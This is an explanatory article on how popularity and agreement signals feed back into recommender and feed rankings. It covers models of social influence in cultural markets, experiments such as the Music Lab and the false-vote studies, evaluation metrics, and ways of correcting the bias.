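# Correcting popularity and consensus signals in recommender and feed systems

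## How popularity and agreement feed back into rankings

A recommender system is software that picks the few items each user will see from a much larger set. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and social networks to fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts that opens with the app. Nobody at these companies can judge millions of items one by one, so the rankings rely on what other people did. Clicks, likes, purchases and plays measure popularity, while signals such as an average star rating or the share of voters who called a comment helpful measure agreement. These signals are useful because something that many people liked is often a reasonable suggestion for the next person. But they also partly reflect the system's earlier choices, since people rarely click on or approve an item they were never shown. Researchers and engineers have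 therefore looked for ways to work out what people would have chosen without the ranking's influence, or at least to keep that influence from compounding.

### From the catalogue to the screen and back

A precise model is too slow to score every item at every visit, so large recommenders narrow the catalogue in stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a paper on an industrial ranking model, gives the usual number of items at each stage. A retrieval stage selects thousands of candidates from about a billion items, a fast scoring stage cuts them to hundreds, and a slower model with more information about the user and the items sets the final order.

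Retrieval now mostly uses a "two-tower" design, as De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca explain in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026). One neural network turns the user into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each item. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a quick measure of how well the user and item match. If the numbers stood for comedy and romance, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a film at (0.8, 0.3) would match at 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. In practice, the model learns the numbers from past interactions, and nobody assigns them meanings. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that models of this family pick up any imbalance in those interactions, including in popularity, so the skew can enter before ranking begins.

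X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its For You feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a paying subscriber's reply through the 2025 version, on its way to a viewer who does not follow that subscriber. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts per visit, and the reply enters through one of about 35 sources that search beyond the accounts the viewer follows. It must be less than 48 hours old and new to the viewer. A model then predicts the probability of each of 15 reactions, such as a like, a reply or a repost, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. By default, it then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the post comes from an unfollowed account, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score. If the reply passes the final filters, it appears in the feed among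 the advertisements.

A feed's value model is the formula that combines several predicted reactions into one ranking score. In the description that X (2026) published with its May 2026 code, the formula is still a weighted sum, with negative weights for reactions such as blocking the author or reporting the post. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and note that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. Counting only likes and replies, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.320 under the 2023 weights, while a post with a 40% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.268. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 and the like weight stays the same, the scores become 0.150 and 0.225, so the second post ranks higher even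 though the predictions haven't changed.

Rankings shape user behaviour, which then trains or feeds the next ranking. Users see a list and click on some of the items, the platform stores their responses, and the next version of the model trains on that data. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a feedback loop from user to data to model and back to user.

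### Two routes for popularity

Popularity gets back into the ranking through the log and through the screen.

Feedback through click logs starts with exposure, meaning how often the system shows an item to users. A widely shown item collects many clicks, the next model trains on those clicks, and the item scores higher. This happens even if no user knows the item is popular. Missing clicks are as misleading as recorded ones. Chen and colleagues point out that when a user has not clicked on an item, either it did not appeal or the user never saw it, and the data do not separate these cases. A model that treats every missing click as dislike will underrate items that few people saw.

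People who see like counts, star averages or bestseller badges beside an item rate or choose differently. This is herding, which Chen and colleagues call conformity bias. They cite work by Krishnan and others in which ratings given before people saw the public's opinion followed a different distribution from ratings given afterwards. A user who planned to give a low score may raise it after seeing that others rated the item highly. The system logs these clicks and ratings with all the others, so the popularity shown on screen also affects the logged data.

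Position bias is the extra attention an item gets from its place in a list, whatever its merit. In Chen and colleagues' causal diagrams, a high position raises the chance that someone sees the item. It also raises the chance that they think well of it, because people trust the system and treat a top spot as a recommendation.

The usual remedies for exposure don't also correct for herding, because they take recorded reactions at face value. Chen and colleagues note that work on missing ratings usually assumes the ratings people did leave are true, and addresses only which ratings are absent. That assumption fails under herding, where the ratings people see influence the ones they leave.

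### Two equally good posts

Suppose posts A and B are equally good, in the sense that 10% of the people who see either one click on it. A starts in the first slot, which all 1,000 of the day's visitors see, while only 300 of them scroll down as far as B. A collects 100 clicks and B collects 30. A ranker that sorts by clicks keeps A on top, so after a second day the totals are 200 and 60, and the gap keeps growing by 70 clicks a day. A stays first permanently, even if it was put there by a coin toss or alphabetical order.

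Being somewhat better would not move B up. If 20% of its 300 daily viewers clicked, it would get only 60 clicks a day. It needs more than a third of them to click to pass the 100 clicks of the post above it, so the ranker will keep a post in the lower position even if it is up to 3.3 times as appealing as the one above it.

Dividing clicks by views corrects for the difference in exposure. Post A, with 100 clicks from 1,000 views, and post B, with 30 clicks from 300 views, both have a click rate of 10%. But a server's records may show only that both posts were sent to 1,000 visitors, which would put B's rate at 3%. A model trained to predict clicks from such records, without accounting for position, will still rank A above B, as a raw click count would. Correcting this requires an estimate of how many visitors reached the second slot. Inverse propensity scoring depends on that estimate because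 it weights each click by one divided by the probability that the user saw the item.

If the feed now shows click counts beside the posts, A's larger count might tempt a few more people, so that 12% of its viewers click instead of 10%. Dividing clicks by the true number of views gives 12% for A and 10% for B. This corrects for exposure, but A still ranks higher because it already had more clicks.

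De Pasquale and colleagues argue that even an exact predictor of what users want would not divide attention fairly, because ranking concentrates attention at the top and turns tiny differences in score into large differences in visibility. A and B are the extreme case, since they do not differ at all. One still has to go first, and on any given day it gets 1,000 views while the other gets 300. Swapping them daily would give each an average of 650 views a day, although each day's split would remain unequal. This is roughly the distinction De Pasquale and colleagues make between fairness over time and fairness at each recommendation.

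X's 48-hour limit prevents any post from holding the top slot permanently, but an author's reputation may still affect how later posts rank. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer examined, the ranking model's inputs still included a reputation score computed from who follows whom, though the published code doesn't show how much weight the score had.

### When a popular item deserves its place

Popularity bias here means recommending popular items more often than users' actual preferences justify. The research literature has no settled definition. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, reviewed 123 papers and found the term used for the skew in the data, for any emphasis on popular items, and for recommending items more often than their popularity would warrant. They find the last definition hard to apply. It is unclear, for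 example, whether a shop that shows its bestsellers to everyone is recommending them more than their popularity warrants. They propose using the term only where the focus on popular items limits the system's value or harms somebody. That is sensible for a company deciding whether to act, but it leaves open how much of an item's popularity came from the ranking. Defining bias by comparing recommendations with users' preferences raises that question directly.

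An uneven distribution does not prove bias, since a product may sell more because it is better or cheaper, and some songs appeal to more people. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe an experiment by Cremonesi and others in which 382 people used a simulated hotel-booking site. When every hotel was available, a plain list of the most popular ones produced the highest average satisfaction. In the high-season version, where the most popular hotels were typically sold out, a hybrid recommender did better. Popular items are also safe suggestions for a new user about whom the system has no information. Some items, however, owe their popularity to fake accounts and bots.

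In most cases, an item's popularity reflects both merit and exposure. Suppose 1,000 people see item A and 30% click on it, while 300 people see item B and 10% click on it. A deserves the top slot, but it gets 300 clicks to B's 30, a ratio of ten to one when the difference in appeal is three to one. A system that allocated later exposure in proportion to clicks would give A far too much. Click counts alone cannot show how much of A's lead came from merit. Measuring that requires knowing who saw each item, or showing items at random to some users and comparing the results. Chen and colleagues list random display as effective but harmful to user experience and profit.

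### Measuring accuracy and spread

Nearly all the research that Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed tests corrections on stored data, so most results are metrics computed from past interactions. Studies report four of these metrics very often.

The most common accuracy score in their review is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives more credit to relevant items near the top of a list. In its usual form, each relevant item scores 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. If a list of three has relevant items in second and third place only, it scores 1.13. The best possible order would score 1.63, so the nDCG is 1.13/1.63, or 0.69.

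Testers often have only clicks to judge relevance by. If they use the 100 and 30 clicks from the example as the relevance of A and B, the order A–B scores a perfect 1 and B–A scores 0.78, although the posts are equally good by construction. A correction can therefore lower measured accuracy just by removing a bias that the test data share. Klimashevskaia and colleagues report a similar problem with precision, the share of recommended items that prove relevant, which can favour algorithms that tend to recommend popular items.

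Coverage is the share of available items that the system recommends to at least one user. If ten users each receive a list of five items, and the lists contain only 20 different items between them from a catalogue of 200, coverage is 10%. In systems where volunteers write notes on other people's posts, coverage is the share of notes that the system labels or displays.

Coverage counts an item shown once the same as an item shown a million times. The Gini index of exposure measures how unequally views are spread. It is 0 when all items get equal exposure and approaches 1 as a few items get all of it. The index is the average gap in views over all ordered pairs of items, including each item paired with itself, divided by twice the mean number of views. For A and B, with 1,000 and 300 views, the average gap is (0 + 700 + 700 + 0)/4 = 350 and the mean is 650, so the index is 350/1,300, or 0.27.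 Adding eight posts that nobody saw raises it to 0.85, so a Gini figure means little unless we know which items it includes.

The average popularity of recommended items is the mean number of past interactions those items have. For a list containing A (100 clicks) and B (30 clicks), it is (100 + 30)/2 = 65. Replacing A with a post that has 10 clicks lowers the average to 20, whether or not the new post is any good. Two questionnaire studies in the survey by Klimashevskaia and colleagues also found that computed popularity measures often correlated poorly with the popularity users perceived. Results for the long tail, the many items that each receive few interactions, depend on where a study sets the cutoff. Many studies count the top 20% of items as popular and the rest as tail, while others use 10% or even 1%.

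### Where a correction can act

Engineers can correct the data before training by removing some records of very popular items or adding information about obscure ones. Klimashevskaia and colleagues classify weighting, such as making B's 30 clicks count as 100, as a correction to training even though it resembles a change to the data, because the weights take effect while the model learns.

Most published methods intervene during training. A typical method adds a term to the loss function that penalises the model for giving an item a high score mainly because the item is popular. The operator sets the weight of this penalty with a coefficient, and a heavier penalty risks a greater loss of accuracy.

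Re-ranking reorders the finished list of candidates without changing the model. It requires few resources and works with almost any model. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, places it at the end of the standard pipeline, where platforms also account for diversity, fairness and their own revenue. However, re-ranking can promote only items that retrieval has already fetched. If an item's numbers are poor because few people saw it, it may not be among the thousands of candidates, let alone the final hundreds.

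The last place where popularity and agreement affect rankings is the formula that combines reactions or votes into a score. Li and Gao call this step "a judgment made by the platform", as opposed to the forecasting before it, and a platform can change it without retraining anything. The formula includes the weights on likes and replies and determines how much each person's approval counts. A plain sum ranks a post with 90 approvals from one political camp above a post with 40 from each of two opposed camps. A bridging score, which credits an item for approval shared by people who usually disagree, would rank the second post higher.

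## Mathematical models of when popularity finds the best items

In the example of posts A and B, a ranker that sorted by clicks kept A on top permanently, although B was just as good. The same feedback loop can also help users, because better items collect approval faster and the ranking then sends more people to them. Several research groups have built simple mathematical models to work out when each outcome occurs. Click logs don't contain an item's true quality, but in a model the researcher sets it for every item and can then check whether the best one ends up on top.

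### The trial-offer market

In a trial-offer market, people first pick something to try, such as a song to play, and then decide whether to buy it. Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2015), in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*, describe each product by its appeal, its quality and its visibility. Appeal is how much people want to try the product before they know it. Quality is the probability that someone who has tried it will buy it. Visibility depends on its slot on the page. The chance that the next visitor tries a product is proportional to

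visibility × (market share)^r

where market share is the product's share of all purchases so far. Appeal enters as a head start, since each product begins with a stock of imaginary purchases equal to its appeal. The exponent r sets how strongly past sales affect the next choice. At r = 0 they have no effect. A product with four times the sales of another gets twice as many trials at r = 0.5, four times as many at r = 1 and sixteen times as many at r = 2, if both are equally visible. The model generalises one that Krumme and others built to reproduce the Music Lab, an online experiment with unknown songs.

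Visitors buy what they try with a probability equal to its quality, so the chance that a product makes the next sale is proportional to visibility × quality × share^r. The market rests when this chance equals the share the product already has, because further sales then leave the shares unchanged. If all slots are equally visible, that means share = c × quality × share^r, with the same constant c for every product. Dividing both sides by share^r gives share^(1−r) = c × quality, and so

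share is proportional to quality^(1/(1−r)).

Even a popularity signal that is weaker than proportional exaggerates differences in quality. If one song is twice as good as another, their sales settle at 2:1 when r = 0 and the exponent is 1. At r = 0.5 the exponent is 2 and sales settle at 4:1. At r = 0.8 the exponent is 5 and sales settle at 32:1, which gives the better song 97% of the market.

However, early luck does not last under such a signal. Suppose r = 0.5 and the better song starts with only 10% of sales. The weights for the next sale are 2 × √0.1 = 0.63 and 1 × √0.9 = 0.95, so the better song gets 40% of the next sales and its share rises. If it starts with 90%, it gets 86% of the next sales and its share falls. Its share holds steady only at 80%. Maldonado and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, with fixed positions, the shares converge to a single steady point with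 probability 1.

Above r = 1, the outcome depends on the initial market shares. At r = 2, the formula gives a balance in which the better song has one third of sales, but any small change in share upsets it. If the better song starts with 40% of the market, it gets 47% of the next sales and eventually takes the whole market. If it starts with 30%, it gets 27% and its share eventually falls to zero. A worse song can win the whole market if its first few buyers happen to come early enough.

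Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues study the borderline case, r = 1, in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2018). If the platform ranks products by quality and puts the best one in the most visible slot, that product ends up with the entire market with probability 1. If all products are equally good and equally visible, the final shares depend only on chance. For two such products that start with one imaginary purchase each, every final split is equally likely.

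### Positions still matter

Visibility multiplies quality in the formula, so a good slot has the same effect as higher quality. If two equally good posts stay in slots that 1,000 and 300 people see, the ratio of their final shares is 3.3:1 when r = 0 and 11:1 when r = 0.5. Damping the signal (using an r below 1) therefore removes the effect of early luck but not the effect of position, which is still larger than it would be at r = 0. Maldonado and colleagues describe the final shares as depending only on quality, which is true when the slots are equally visible or when quality decides which post gets which slot.

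If sales determine the slots, the convergence proof no longer applies. Maldonado and colleagues simulated that case with 50 songs, using slot visibilities modelled on the Music Lab. Damping made the popularity ranking less erratic, but ranking by quality still produced more downloads at every signal strength they tried. The gap was widest when the worst songs had the most appeal and r was 2, with the popularity ranking getting only about a third as many downloads as the quality ranking.

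### How far down the list people look

Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, varied how much of a popularity ranking people explore. In their model, item qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At each step, a person picks from the popularity ranking with probability β and otherwise picks an item with probability proportional to its quality. Picks from the ranking have probability proportional to 1/rank^α, where α represents the effort of exploring. The tenth item is as likely to be picked as the first at α = 0, a tenth as likely at α = 1 and a hundredth as likely at α = 2.

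When everybody picks by quality, the average quality of the picks is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for random picks. Nematzadeh and colleagues simulated a million picks 1,000 times for each combination of α and β. Average quality was highest at α = 1 with about 40% of the picks made from the ranking (β ≈ 0.4). At α = 0, people who use the ranking are picking at random, which lowers the average. With β = 0.4, it drops to 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.60. At α = 2, people crowd onto the first few items before the informed picks have sorted them, so a mediocre item that leads early can stay in front.

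A platform could miss this failure if it checked only how closely the popularity ranking of all items matches their quality ranking. In the simulations, the two rankings matched closely at high α even when average quality was poor. Items outside the top got nearly all their picks from people choosing by quality, so they were ranked in the right order. The few items at the top took most of the attention, but they got there largely by luck.

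Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, assume that nobody can judge the whole catalogue. Each user looks at K items, drawn with the same 1/rank^α weights, and picks the best of them. The paper calculates how large K must be to guarantee that the popularity order eventually matches the quality order, whatever happened early on. With random display (α = 0), comparing two items is enough, because better items win more comparisons regardless of their current rank. When α is above 0 and up to 1, which the paper calls the harmful regime, the necessary K grows without limit as the catalogue grows. When α is above 1, the benign regime, a small K is enough for a catalogue of any size, although the best item gets a growing share of the picks as α rises.

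A mild preference for popular items can do more damage than a strong one. Suppose that the second-best film in a catalogue of 100 has become more popular than the best, that α is 0.5, and that users compare two films at a time. The second-best film appears more often than the best, and it beats any of the 98 worse films it appears with. In the simplest version of the model, where the same film can appear twice in one comparison, the second-best film gets 10.1% of the picks and the best gets 7.5%, so the second-best stays ahead. The best film overtakes it only if users compare at least nine films at a time. When α is high and the films in each comparison must all be different, the two leading films keep appearing together and users choose the better one.

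The best setting found by Nematzadeh and colleagues, α = 1, lies inside this harmful regime. The two results are compatible because Nematzadeh and colleagues measure the average quality of what people pick, while Gaeta and colleagues require the popularity order to be exactly right. With ten items, α = 1 and K = 2, the model has three possible wrong outcomes, and each only reorders the best two or three items. Users lose very little from this, though it may matter a lot to the maker of the best item.

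Both models depend on enough people judging for themselves. Gaeta and colleagues also added users who always take the current bestseller. With random display, 100 items and K = 2, the second-best item can hold first place permanently if slightly more than one user in 5,000 behaves this way. If half of users do, the exact order is not guaranteed, however carefully the others compare items.

### When the majority's choice is a good recommendation

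In *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, Cañamares and Castells (2018) model how people come to rate items. A person has to discover an item and then decide to rate it, and either step may depend on whether the person likes the item, on which item it is, or on both. The paper compares popularity, defined as the number of positive ratings, with the average rating, simplified to the share of ratings that are positive. Both produce one list for everybody, so "optimal" here means the best list that ignores individual taste.

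Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 600 would like song X and 300 would like song Y. If half of the people who would like each song find and rate it, X gets 300 positive ratings and Y gets 150, so popularity ranks them correctly. Cañamares and Castells prove that popularity and the average rating are both optimal whenever the chance of a rating depends only on whether the person likes the item. This holds whether people are more likely to rate things they like or things they dislike, as long as that tendency is the same for every item.

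Now suppose advertising brings Y to 400 people and X to 100, regardless of taste. Y collects 120 positive ratings and X collects 60, so popularity ranks the worse song first. The average rating still ranks them correctly, at 30% for Y and 60% for X. When exposure does not depend on taste, the average rating is optimal, and popularity works only if items differ more in appeal than in exposure. If Y had reached 150 people, it would have had 45 positive ratings and X would have stayed ahead. When differences in exposure are much larger than differences in appeal, following popularity is no better than recommending at random.

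The average rating can also fail when discovery depends on both the item and the person's taste. Suppose Y's promoter targets likely fans and reaches 40% of the people who would like the song but only 5% of the rest. Y then has 120 positive ratings and 35 negative ones, an approval rate of 77%, and beats X on both measures. Cañamares and Castells show that any result is possible in this general case. When they averaged over randomly drawn probabilities, popularity did only slightly better than random, and the average rating did better than popularity. A standard test on logged ratings would have shown popularity as nearly perfect, because the log is biased in the same way as popularity.

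Cañamares and Castells also checked the theory on music. About 1,000 paid participants each heard roughly 100 randomly assigned tracks and said whether they liked them and whether they already knew them. The random assignment gave an unbiased measure of taste, and the participants' ratings of tracks they already knew served as a biased log. When tracks were ranked by positive ratings from that log, the top recommendation was slightly worse than a random one. The tracks were drawn at random from a large music database, so the result doesn't show that bestseller lists usually fail. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, report that later experiments found high agreement between tests on biased and unbiased data.

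### What self-amplifying popularity costs users

*Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) measures welfare as the total quality of the items users choose. In its model, a user's inclination to pick an item is the sum of the item's quality and the effects of its popularity and position. The popularity effect grows each time the item is selected, up to a ceiling. The ranker has to infer quality from users' selections alone.

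It may be impossible to learn from users' choices which item is better. Suppose song A has a quality of 0.2 and, once popular, gains a pull of 0.8 from its popularity, while song B has a quality of −0.2 and gains a pull of 1.2. Both totals are 1, which in the model means that 73% of users shown either song alone will pick it. Swapping the two songs' numbers would make B the better song but leave both totals at 1. Once both songs have gained their full pull from popularity, more data cannot reveal which is better. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that every ranking algorithm faces some case like this, in which its total welfare loss, compared with the best possible ranker, grows in proportion to the number of visits.

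The loss shrinks if users vary enough in how quality and popularity affect them, because comparing their choices then separates the two influences. For that case, the paper gives an algorithm that estimates both influences and sometimes explores by showing items it is unsure about. Its total welfare loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so with 100 times as many visits, the total loss is about ten times as large and the loss per visit falls to about a tenth. In simulations, the algorithm did worse without exploration, and also when it ignored popularity's influence on users.

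A ranker can create the problem even if users ignore popularity. Tennenholtz and colleagues simulated a ranker that sorted items by past selections, with users whose choices depended only on quality and position. Depending on luck, either good or poor items got ahead early and stayed at the top.

Whether popularity's pull harms anyone also depends on what users value. Some people enjoy a film more because they can talk about it with friends who have seen it. Tennenholtz and colleagues note that a ranker that ignores the pull may serve such users reasonably well, since a popular item is worth more to them.

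### Damping, quality rankings and random display

The models support three corrections with different drawbacks. The simplest is damping, in which a ranker uses the square root of an item's sales, so that a lead of 100 to 1 counts as 10 to 1. Damping people's reactions to a number on the screen is harder, because the platform controls the display but not how people respond to it. In the model, displaying the square root of past purchases is equivalent to r = 0.5 only if people respond in proportion to the number they see.

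Damping can also reduce sales. Maldonado and colleagues give an example with two equally visible products, where visitors buy the first every time they try it and the second 40% of the time. The first has an initial appeal of 1, and the second 0.3. Without a sales signal, visitors make 0.86 purchases on average. With a signal at r = 0.5, they make 0.83, because the damped signal replaces an initial appeal that was already steering them well. At r = 1 the average would approach 1, but the first product would have a monopoly.

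Ranking by estimated quality has the strongest theoretical support. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that a ranker that knows the qualities loses only a limited amount of welfare compared with the best possible ranker, however long it runs. In a trial-offer market, purchases divided by trials give a rough estimate of quality. If two items have true purchase rates of 10% and 12% and each has had 1,000 trials, random variation will put them in the wrong order about one time in thirteen.

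The effect of such a mistake depends on how much more visible the first slot is than the second. Suppose the ranker never revises its order and r = 1. If the top two slots have visibilities of 0.80 and 0.75, the better item still wins from second place, because 0.12 × 0.75 is more than 0.10 × 0.80. If only 30% as many people see the second slot as the first, the worse item takes the whole market. With r = 0.5, the better item would keep about 11% of sales, and those sales would supply the data to correct the order. Damping is therefore useful even to a platform that ranks by quality, because it limits the harm from bad estimates.

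The ranking that sells the most does not always follow quality either. In another of Maldonado and colleagues' examples, with r = 0.3, one product is far better than the other two. Moving the worst product up to second place raises purchases from 0.80 to 0.92 per visitor, because it is so unattractive that people turn to the best one. A platform that optimised only for sales would therefore rank the second-best product last.

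Showing items at random produces evidence that the existing ranking has not influenced. Castells and Jannach describe the aim as pleasing users and learning from them at the same time. But randomising the whole display for every visitor gives them worse items. In Gaeta and colleagues' model, users who compare two random items out of 100 choose one that is, on average, about 67th from the bottom. The correct popularity order emerges, but users don't benefit from it if the display stays random. It is better to randomise a small part of the display, or only the items whose quality is uncertain, as Tennenholtz and colleagues' algorithm does.

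### One quality for everyone, and time to find it

Most of these results assume that everyone would rank the items in the same order. Suppose instead that 60% of visitors like only jazz and 40% like only metal. Averaged over visitors, a jazz album has a quality of 0.6 and a metal album 0.4. Under a quality ranking with r = 1, jazz takes the whole market and 60% of visitors buy. That is the best possible result if each album has a single quality score, but all visitors would buy if each were shown an album in the genre they like.

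Gaeta and colleagues tried two and three groups of users with different, randomly chosen preferences over ten items. Users had to compare more items before the number of possible final orders fell, and with two groups several orders usually remained possible. The average quality of the picks, as each group judged it, tended to fall with more groups. Tennenholtz and colleagues allow quality to differ between users, but their algorithm needs features that predict those differences.

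Quality also has to stay the same long enough for shares to settle. In Maldonado and colleagues' five-song simulation, shares settled after about 10,000 visitors when r was 0.5 or less. In one of Gaeta and colleagues' simulations with three groups of users, the shares of ten items took about a million interactions to settle. Such a delay may be acceptable for songs or films, which stay in a catalogue for years. For posts that can no longer be recommended after 48 hours, as on X, early luck may decide most of what people see before the long-run results apply.

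The trial-offer models also assume that popularity affects which items people try but not how they judge them afterwards, so purchases divided by trials can measure quality. If a high count also makes people more willing to buy a song they have just heard, it inflates this ratio, just as the visible click count inflated post A's click rate.

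## Experiments on how visible counts and ratings sway people

The trial-offer models assume that past sales influence people's choices. Several research teams have measured this influence by showing a count or score to some people, hiding or falsifying it for others, and comparing the groups' behavior. Because what each person sees is randomized, any systematic difference between the groups comes from the change to the display, not from the quality of the items.

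### The Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports two experiments on the Music Lab, a website where visitors could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The experiments had 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers. In each experiment, the site randomly assigned every visitor to one of nine versions. One version showed only band and song names. The other eight, called "worlds", also showed how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the experimenters could watch the same market run eight times.

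In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a new random order, so a song's count did not affect its position. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that visitors still had about a 20% chance of playing whichever song was most popular at the time, compared with 7% for a song of average popularity. In the second experiment, the worlds listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The chance of playing the top song rose to almost 50%, while the chance for a song in the middle fell to about 5%.

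Downloads became more unequal as a result. Their Gini index ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. In both experiments, every world had more unequal downloads than the version without counts, which had an index of 0.19 in the second experiment.

Success also depended more on luck. Salganik and colleagues measured how much a song's market share differed between two worlds, averaged over all songs and pairs of worlds. These gaps were larger than the gaps between random halves of the group that saw no counts. They were about 50% larger in the second experiment than in the first, although that increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). Salganik and colleagues also used a song's popularity among people who saw no counts as a measure of its quality. By that measure, the strongest songs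 seldom flopped and the weakest seldom became hits, but apart from that a song could end up almost anywhere.

The first experiment isolates the effect of the counts, because positions were random. The second adds the effect of position, but nobody saw a sorted list without counts, so we can't tell how much of the extra inequality position alone would have caused. The second experiment also used a column instead of a grid, and it ran later with different participants, 74% of whom were female, compared with 36% in the first.

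A song's average rank across the eight worlds hardly changed between the two experiments (the correlation was 0.93). Averaging eight histories cancels much of the luck, but a real platform can't do this because it has only one history.

Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants, divided between two worlds and a version without counts. Inequality in the two worlds was about the same as before, but success was more predictable. They suspect this was because the new participants played an average of 7.2 songs, compared with 3.5 before, and so were less likely to miss the good ones. That would fit the model of Gaeta and colleagues, in which the popularity order improves when users compare more items.

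The repeat is also relevant to the trial-offer models' assumption that counts affect what people try but not how they judge it. Participants who saw counts downloaded 19% of the songs they played, compared with 14% for those who saw none. The counts may have made people like the songs more, or they may have steered people towards better songs, which would raise the download rate without changing anyone's judgement.

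### Whether a false lead lasts

Salganik and Watts then tried to create hits artificially. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they swapped songs' download counts to invert the true popularity order, then let 12,207 participants continue from the false counts. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inverted order did not hold across the market as a whole.

*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed the Music Lab data and other experiments in which an inferior option had a head start. In each experiment, the better option was gaining ground. In the Music Lab, the mismatch between quality and popularity had largely disappeared by the end of the trials and still seemed to be shrinking.

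Van de Rijt argues that a false lead lasts only if people who see it choose the inferior option at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose that 15% of people would choose the inferior option, A, without information about others' choices, but that 95% of the first group choose it. If the next group goes halfway between its own preference and the crowd's, 55% choose A. With groups of equal size, A's overall share drops to 75%, so only 45% of the third group choose it, and the share keeps falling towards 15%. As in the trial-offer model when r is below 1, people follow the crowd at every step, but not closely enough to sustain the lead.

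Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option eventually won in every trial. This is good evidence that visible counts alone cannot usually keep a bad item on top. But this conclusion assumes that unpopular options remain as easy to find as popular ones. All 48 Music Lab songs fitted on one menu, while a feed may rank an unpopular post so low that almost nobody sees it. Good items may also recover too slowly for this to help short-lived posts, since even the Music Lab trials ended before the recovery was complete.

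### One false vote

Even a single vote can affect what others do. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave some comments on a news site a false upvote, gave others a false downvote and left the rest alone. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

A false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment. If 50 out of 1,000 viewers would have upvoted an untouched comment, 66 would upvote it after the false vote. The effect accumulated, and final ratings were 25% higher on average. False downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they also prompted other people to upvote the comment, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out.

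The extra upvotes could have come from people changing their minds or from more people voting. Suppose a comment would normally get 6 upvotes and 4 downvotes. If the false vote only drew more attention to it, it might get 12 and 8. Its net score would double from 2 to 4, but its approval rate would still be 60%, so a site could correct for the extra votes by using the rate. If the false vote also changed opinions, the comment might get 13 and 7, and its approval rate would be too high, at 65%.

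Muchnik and colleagues found a mixture of higher turnout and changed opinions. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), a summary on his website, Taylor explains that the researchers followed the same users over time to see who voted and how. The false votes brought in more voters, but there was little sign that they disproportionately brought in people who usually vote up. The false votes also changed the proportion of upvotes within groups of users, which is evidence of changed opinions. Dividing upvotes by all votes would therefore leave some of the herding in place.

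Subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct for herding, because the effect varied by topic. Comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed positive herding, while those on economics, IT and general news did not. The effect also depended on whether people were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies. The experiment showed that a visible vote causes herding, but it did not test any formula for removing it from the final scores.

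### Ranking and the visible score

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where users submit posts to topic communities and vote on them. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked 93,019 new posts and randomly gave each an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Four days later it recorded the final scores, and Glenski and Weninger removed their own votes from them.

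An upvote raised a post's final score by 11.02% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5.15%. These averages depend heavily on a few hits, because most posts ended with a score of 2 or less while a few reached the thousands. Upvoted posts also did better, and downvoted posts worse, in rank-based tests, which a few hits cannot dominate. Upvoted posts were 24.6% more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 2,000, but a downvote had little effect on a post's chance of becoming a hit.

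Reddit shows a post's score and also uses it to rank the post, so the false vote could affect later votes through either the visible score or the rank. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the effect to ranking, because an upvote puts a post in front of more people and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. Their experiment can't confirm this, since it changed the score and the rank together. The site that Muchnik and colleagues studied listed comments by time, so a false vote could not change their position. The 25% increase they found is therefore better evidence for the effect of the visible score.

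Glenski and Weninger also mention a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little influence on their own. Those users may have been partly right if the extra votes came mainly from more people seeing a post, rather than from the random votes changing what each person thought of it.

The difference in ranking may also explain why false downvotes did lasting damage on Reddit but not on the other site. Readers can correct an unfair score only if they see the item. In a separate experiment on Reddit comments, a false downvote cut the average final score by 37.4%. Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments under a post by default, and Glenski and Weninger think one downvote may have been enough to push a comment out of view. Friendships are another possible explanation, since Reddit users rarely know each other. Duncan Watts told MIT News that friends on the other site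 tended to counteract negative votes.

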